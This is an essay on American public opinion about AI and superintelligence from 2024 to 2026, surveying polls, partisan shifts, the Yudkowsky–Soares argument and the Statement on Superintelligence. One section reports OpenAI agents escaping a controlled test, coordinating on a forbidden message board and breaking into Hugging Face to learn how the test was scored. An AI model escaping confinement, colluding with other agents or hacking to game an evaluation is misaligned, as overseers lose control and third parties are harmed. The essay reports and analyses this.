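Anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that nothing had changed. The totals also imply that, in both years, people who belonged to neither party were less confident than Democrats or Republicans, because the overall figure would otherwise have been higher.

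The 2026 survey of 5,154 adults was not based on a probability sample, but Pew Research Center found a similar shift using a random one. Between 2024 and February 2026, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. Views of American AI companies hardly differed by party in 2024, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in the companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

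Donald Trump returned to the presidency between the surveys, and his administration promoted AI and removed earlier rules on it. The Washington Times (2026) connects this with a poll in which the parties rated AI companies about equally in 2024 and then moved far apart. The timing fits, and the explanation is especially plausible for Democrats' loss of confidence in regulation, since they oppose the government that would regulate AI. If it is right, Democrats' distrust of AI is partly distrust of the people now associated with it, and the parties might well swap back under a Democratic president who promoted AI, though nobody has tested this yet.

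In 2018, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support developing AI, according to GovAI. In April 2023, 30% of both Democrats and Republicans told Morning Consult they were very concerned about the singularity. By autumn 2025, Republicans made up 47% of the small group in Bryson Gillette's poll who accepted the development of superhuman AI under current conditions, so opinion on superintelligence may be following opinion on AI in general.

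The reversal has not divided the parties much on policy. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. Coelho and colleagues found no connection between politics and attitudes to AI, but more than four-fifths of their participants placed themselves between the far left and the centre, so the study had few conservatives to compare them with.

### Does knowledge bring approval?

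Coelho and colleagues found almost no correlation between attitudes to AI and either education (−0.02) or programming skill (0.00), although they write in their discussion that programmers were more positive. Programmers did expect somewhat less harm from the singularity. The correlations give little support to the idea, often held by people who work on a technology, that the public would approve of it if they understood it better. Coelho and colleagues lean toward this idea when they recommend education campaigns to correct misconceptions about AI.

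Whether people who know more about AI are more likely to welcome it depends heavily on how one measures knowledge. In Sweden, people who rated their own knowledge of AI as good had 2.8 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics. Their odds of being optimistic rather than ambivalent were not clearly higher, so feeling informed was linked more closely to thinking AI matters than to thinking it is good. People's ratings of their own knowledge are also a poor guide to what they know. In a Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and adults overall got 48%. Random guessing would have got about 50% right if everyone had to choose one answer or the other.

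Bryson Gillette's poll measured both kinds of knowledge. It tested people on 16 items about what AI can already do, and those who scored higher were more cautious about superhuman AI:

| | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Against developing it under current conditions | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Accept its development under current conditions | 13% | 15% | 23% |
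| Call possible human extinction a good reason not to develop it | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Call solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it | 69% | 67% | 59% |

People who claimed to be knowledgeable leaned the other way. Among those who said they had advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, as did 52% of those who worked in AI, but so did 39% of low scorers. Many of these people may agree with whatever a pollster proposes. Heavily regulated development was even more popular with the AI workers, so at least a few of them must have supported both.

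The choice of test questions casts doubt on the conclusion that real knowledge makes people afraid. Some questions asked whether AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, and the correct answer was yes. Someone who had followed the warnings about AI would get these right and would also be likely to oppose superhuman AI, so a fairer comparison would leave those questions out of the score. Low scorers were also less impressed by both the benefits and the risks, and people who click through a survey without reading it would produce the same pattern.

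AI researchers also don't fit a simple rule linking knowledge to opinion. They are more favourable to AI than the public, but those who have thought most about its risks give higher odds of disaster. Testing whether knowledge changes opinion would require teaching a random half of a sample about AI and then surveying everyone. The result might still depend on the syllabus, since a lesson on how AI designs new proteins and one on how it resists shutdown would both be accurate but could shift opinion in different directions.

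## 2025 and 2026: superintelligence becomes a political question

In June 2025 the head of OpenAI announced that the singularity had begun and would be gentle. That September two researchers published a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, and in October a group ranging from Steve Bannon to Prince Harry called for a ban on building it. A year later several heads of AI companies were asking for a slowdown, and President Trump was resisting one. Most Americans polled on the dispute favoured caution, as they had before the alarming events of 2026.

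### An essay, a book and a statement

Sam Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity" begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Much of his argument is about how quickly people get used to advances. Someone amazed that AI can write a good paragraph soon asks when it will write a good novel, so "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". He expected AI to start finding new insights in 2026, and intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s. He admitted that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but said the world would be getting rich so fast that it could consider policies it had never been able to afford.

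Altman announces that we have passed the event horizon and then describes the next decade, although Vinge had used the term to mean a point beyond which nobody can predict. Altman says little about the danger, though in 2015 he had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He plans to solve the alignment problem first, which means getting AI to act on what people really want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts but objected that he was reassuring people about an outcome that would be bad by default.

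Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the first step of that plan will fail. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers grow modern AI more than they design it. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, without knowing what those numbers make it want.
2. Training that rewards good behaviour can leave a system with motives that only partly overlap with it. Evolution shaped people to seek energy-rich food, and people invented sweeteners with no calories.
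3. A superintelligence with odd motives would find uses for the matter and energy that people need to live, and would win any conflict over them.
4. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should agree to stop the research everywhere and monitor all large collections of AI chips. Their book became a New York Times best-seller, and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, endorsed it. Reviewers were divided, and New Scientist denied in its headline that AI was going to kill us all. The philosopher William MacAskill, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, thought the book relied too heavily on a sudden leap in ability. He argued that if progress is gradual, developers can find and correct bad motives in weaker systems first. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method that works on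 a machine too weak to overpower people may fail on one strong enough to do so. The disagreement is mostly about how much developers can learn about strong systems from weak ones, which is hard to settle before the strong ones exist.

On October 22 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 800 people had signed when it was released, and the total later passed 100,000. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an adviser to the Vatican, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.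 The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

The prohibition would not apply to ordinary AI products, which probably helped such different people agree on it. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or what to do about a country that ignored the ban. Its second condition gives the public a kind of veto, so it is important to know what the public thinks.

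### What the 64% wanted

Three days before the statement, the institute had published the results of the survey that Bryson Gillette conducted for it among 2,000 American adults. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever, and that 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The 64% combines two answers. Bryson Gillette gives the share who said "never", and subtraction gives approximate figures for two of the others:

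| How should superhuman AI be developed? | Share |
|---|---|
| Never | 30% |
| Only once it is confirmed to be safe and controllable | About 34% |
| Answers classed as ambiguous | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | About 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% |

Adding the first two rows is a fair way to count the people who reject the present course. But someone in the second row might welcome superintelligence in ten years, while someone in the first would still oppose it.

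The 5% figure is more misleading. The institute describes it as the share who support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", but it excludes the people who chose normal business processes, who were also content to let companies continue. Including them gives 16%, which is a better estimate of support for the status quo.

Before answering, respondents read that superhuman AI means systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The examples included scientific discoveries beyond the reach of human researchers and planning that can "outmaneuver human organizations". Respondents also read that many researchers think such systems could follow within months or even weeks of expert-level AI, which performs as well as skilled human experts. Finally, they read that proponents promise enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

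This is a clearer explanation than most pollsters give, though the word "outmaneuver" and the mention of weeks may have made some people more nervous. Respondents didn't believe everything they read, since few thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. They also distinguished between the two kinds of AI. For expert-level AI, 17% said "never" and 40% wanted a halt until it was proven safe.

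The institute, which was campaigning for a ban at the time, concluded that the results gave policymakers a "clear mandate". "Mandate" is a strong word for opinions that many people may have formed a few minutes after reading a definition. In the same survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% supported both. They may have wanted a pause first and regulated development later, or they may have agreed with anything that sounded careful. The survey also found that 67% expected someone to build superhuman AI, so at least 31% expected this to happen but didn't want it under current conditions.

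A poll from before the essay, the book and the statement suggests that the institute did not create the preference for caution. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported in May that 77% of Americans wanted companies to take their time over AI and avoid mistakes, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted companies to move quickly and accept mistakes. Few people would choose mistakes, and the question was about AI in general, but it didn't mention extinction or superintelligence.

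### Polls from the first half of 2026

Americans became more pessimistic about AI between April 2025 and March 2026. The share who expected it to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% to 55%, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll, which surveys a random sample by telephone. Jobs may be part of the reason, because the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose even more, from 56% to 70%.

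Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found a similar change, with the share who think AI does more harm than good rising from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. But the figure had been 40% in 2023, so concern seems to have returned to its earlier level after two calmer years. Gallup also offered "equal amounts of harm and good" as an answer, which 52% chose, so its percentages aren't comparable with Quinnipiac's. Among adults under 30, however, the share expecting more harm rose above its earlier level, from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

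Most people already thought AI was moving too fast. In January, 59% of respondents to a Fox News poll said so, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May, 71% said so in YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026). Different pollsters ran the two surveys, so the gap between the figures doesn't show a rise.

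The Annenberg Public Policy Center could measure change more precisely because it interviewed 1,241 people twice, in February–March and again in June–July. In its full samples, the share who expected AI to affect the country negatively over ten years went from 42% to 39%, a difference that chance could explain. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, too large a change to be due to chance, apparently without a matching rise in pessimism about AI.

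Annenberg's figures also suggest that people's opinions about AI in general are fairly stable, rather than made up for the pollster. The correlation between each person's two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, almost as high as the 0.66 for how often they used AI, which is a fact about their own lives. But Annenberg didn't ask about extinction or superintelligence.

In June the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that had polled voters about preventing superintelligence in 2023, asked about smarter-than-human AI again. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 82% of 1,007 likely voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8% disagreed. The respondents came from panels that anyone can join. It is also hard to disagree with a requirement for control when no drawback is mentioned, which may be why the figure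 is so much higher than the Future of Life Institute's 64%.

The same survey contains a more informative experiment of sorts, because voters had to choose between pairs of policies:

| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

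The ban would have stopped companies from building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. It got 63% support when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. Most of these voters seem to have wanted some form of regulation, and accepted a ban when the only alternative was none.

### The break-in and the resignation

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped a controlled test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Neither company knew about it at first. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

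The incident resembled the warnings in some ways, as the agents had escaped confinement and pursued an aim their makers hadn't given them. But the aim was petty, and nobody died. The incident could support the second step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, about odd motives, or MacAskill's reply that developers will be able to study such motives while the systems are still weak.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of such a catastrophe within a decade at more than 10%.

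By the middle of the month, Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all called for slowing the development of advanced AI, fifteen months after Altman described a gentle singularity. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and testing.

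### What Americans wanted in September 2026

Pollsters responded within days. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll that Public First conducted for Politico. Reuters ran a poll with Ipsos, and Quinnipiac repeated some of its March questions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation. AP-NORC drew its respondents from a random panel.

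| Poll | Interviews | Question | Favoured caution | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | September 13–15 | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue for the benefits? | 48% pause | 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 17–20 | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good | 13% bad |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast | 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
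| Quinnipiac | Released September 30 | Which of four courses should AI companies take? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down | 23% another course or no opinion |

Respondents favored caution in every poll, but support for stopping was 48% in one and 30% in another. Politico's respondents had to choose between pausing and continuing, and those who wanted something in between probably split between the two. Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down, which was the most popular answer. The CBS News poll published on September 18 also found that Americans wanted to slow AI without stopping it.

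According to Labow, most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%) thought AI was developing too fast. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. On Trump's handling of AI, 67% disapproved.

His argument about China had limited appeal too. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said developing AI safely was more important than keeping a lead over other countries, and 23% said the opposite. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half thought the same about competing with China.

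Politico's poll also asked how great a risk there was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Of those polled, 17% said it was almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Most headlines give the total, 63%, but that probably includes people like Ruth, the invented nurse, who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten and could easily call that a moderate risk.

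Americans were more likely to think AI leaders' warnings were sincere than to trust the leaders themselves. Anadolu Agency reports that about half thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction really believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make their products seem more powerful. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These views are compatible, since someone can be sincere about a danger and still be the wrong person to manage it.

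Even after the break-in, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. A ban on superintelligence would do little about misuse, because AI can already help criminals.

### Whether the events changed minds

The questions that pollsters repeated show little sign that the break-in and the resignation turned people against AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. Reuters correctly called this a new high, but the pollsters had only been asking the question since March. The poll surveyed 1,277 people in September and a similar number in August, so the margin of error for the change is about 4 points, and the rise could be due to chance.

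August is also a poor baseline for measuring the effect of the break-in, which happened in July. At best, the comparison measures the effects of Coxon's resignation and the company heads' warnings.

Quinnipiac asked about harm before and after both events, and the share expecting more harm than good went from 55% in March to 53% in September. If the September poll was as precise as the March one, a true rise of more than about 3 points is unlikely. AP-NORC's 64% is also almost the same as the 63% who told Pew in February that AI was advancing too quickly. All of the large increases in Quinnipiac's series came before the summer.

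However, someone could read about the break-in and become much more afraid of a future superintelligence without changing how they expect AI to affect their daily life, so questions about daily life may miss that fear. Questions about extinction would be a better test, and they do suggest a change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that in September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. In March 2025, YouGov had found only 37% of all adults concerned. The national figure must have risen in between, unless moderates were far less concerned than both other groups.

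YouGov's figures don't show when in those eighteen months it rose. The book, the statement, the break-in and a year of news about jobs all fall within the period. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from September 18 to 21, fits the idea that the latest events mattered, but it also shows a divided response, with 53% of Democrats and only 29% of Republicans considering the risks of AI very serious. If events alone had changed people's minds, we would expect similar changes in both parties.

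In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. The answers stayed steady probably because many Americans already distrusted AI and wanted it to slow down, so the news confirmed views they were already giving pollsters.

### Why few voters made it a priority

In The Argument's poll, which came before the break-in, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think this is because the danger remains theoretical until voters see it in their own lives. They point out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

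Other polls support them. In March, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. In Annenberg's two surveys, only opinion about data centres near people's homes moved sharply.

Some worry about AI must also be counted under other issues. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. If a pollster asked for his two top issues, he might well say "jobs". In a poll that RealClearPolling cites, 29% gave higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, ahead of the 21% who named job loss. People worried about electricity costs would probably tell a pollster "the cost of living".

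Voters who fear extinction may also see no way to vote on it. The 39% who believe neither party can be trusted with AI have little reason to base their vote on it. The limit of two answers also matters, since more than a third of people in Public First's 15-country poll counted AI development among their top concerns.

Jain doesn't expect the ranking to stay low forever. He compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly Republicans would suffer after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis would make AI a priority. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, although people who predict that an issue will matter don't always mean that it will matter to them.

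### The case for welcoming superintelligence

The best argument for building superintelligence soon is that about 60 million people die every year, most of them from disease. If a superintelligence could prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would result in 60 million preventable deaths, far more than any war has caused in a year.

But a little over 8 billion people are alive, so lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives on average. A year's delay would therefore be worth it if it lowered the risk by more than about three-quarters of a point. Anyone who also counts future generations should accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction. Supporters of speed can reasonably reply that a delay may not lower the risk at all. If careful companies stop and careless ones catch up, people would go without the cures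 during the delay and be no safer.

The calculation also assumes that only a superintelligence could find the cures, but many Americans seem to hope that weaker AI could. In Bryson Gillette's polling, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while 58% called "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to develop superhuman AI. The larger promise was less popular, perhaps because people find it harder to believe or don't want to live for ever. If AI no better than the best human doctors and scientists can cure most diseases, there is less reason to risk building anything stronger.

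The public is most hopeful about AI in medicine. Annenberg asked about AI's effects in 13 areas over its two surveys, and medical research was the only one where more people expected a positive effect (57%) than a negative one (16%). For jobs, 12% expected a positive effect and 58% a negative one. People also give AI companies some credit for good intentions. CBS News (2026) found in May that 71% of Americans thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances and 78% thought they were trying to give themselves more power, so at least 49% must have believed both.

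Hopes for AI in science generally are more mixed. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found in July that 45% of Americans thought using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% thought it would make life worse. But 70% expected harmful unintended outcomes, while 52% expected valuable ones, and 59% thought it would cross boundaries that should not be crossed.

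The September polls were conducted before AI's advances in mathematics and medicine later that autumn, so they can't show whether those advances changed any of this. Good news about medicine might not change opinion much, since most people already expected it. A mathematical breakthrough could make people either more favorable or more wary, since a machine that can solve a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for a century might also be harder to control.

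The closest evidence comes from Bryson Gillette's test of how much people knew about AI's abilities. Among high scorers, 91% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 68% of low scorers. But high scorers were also more likely to oppose developing it under current conditions, by 71% to 45%.
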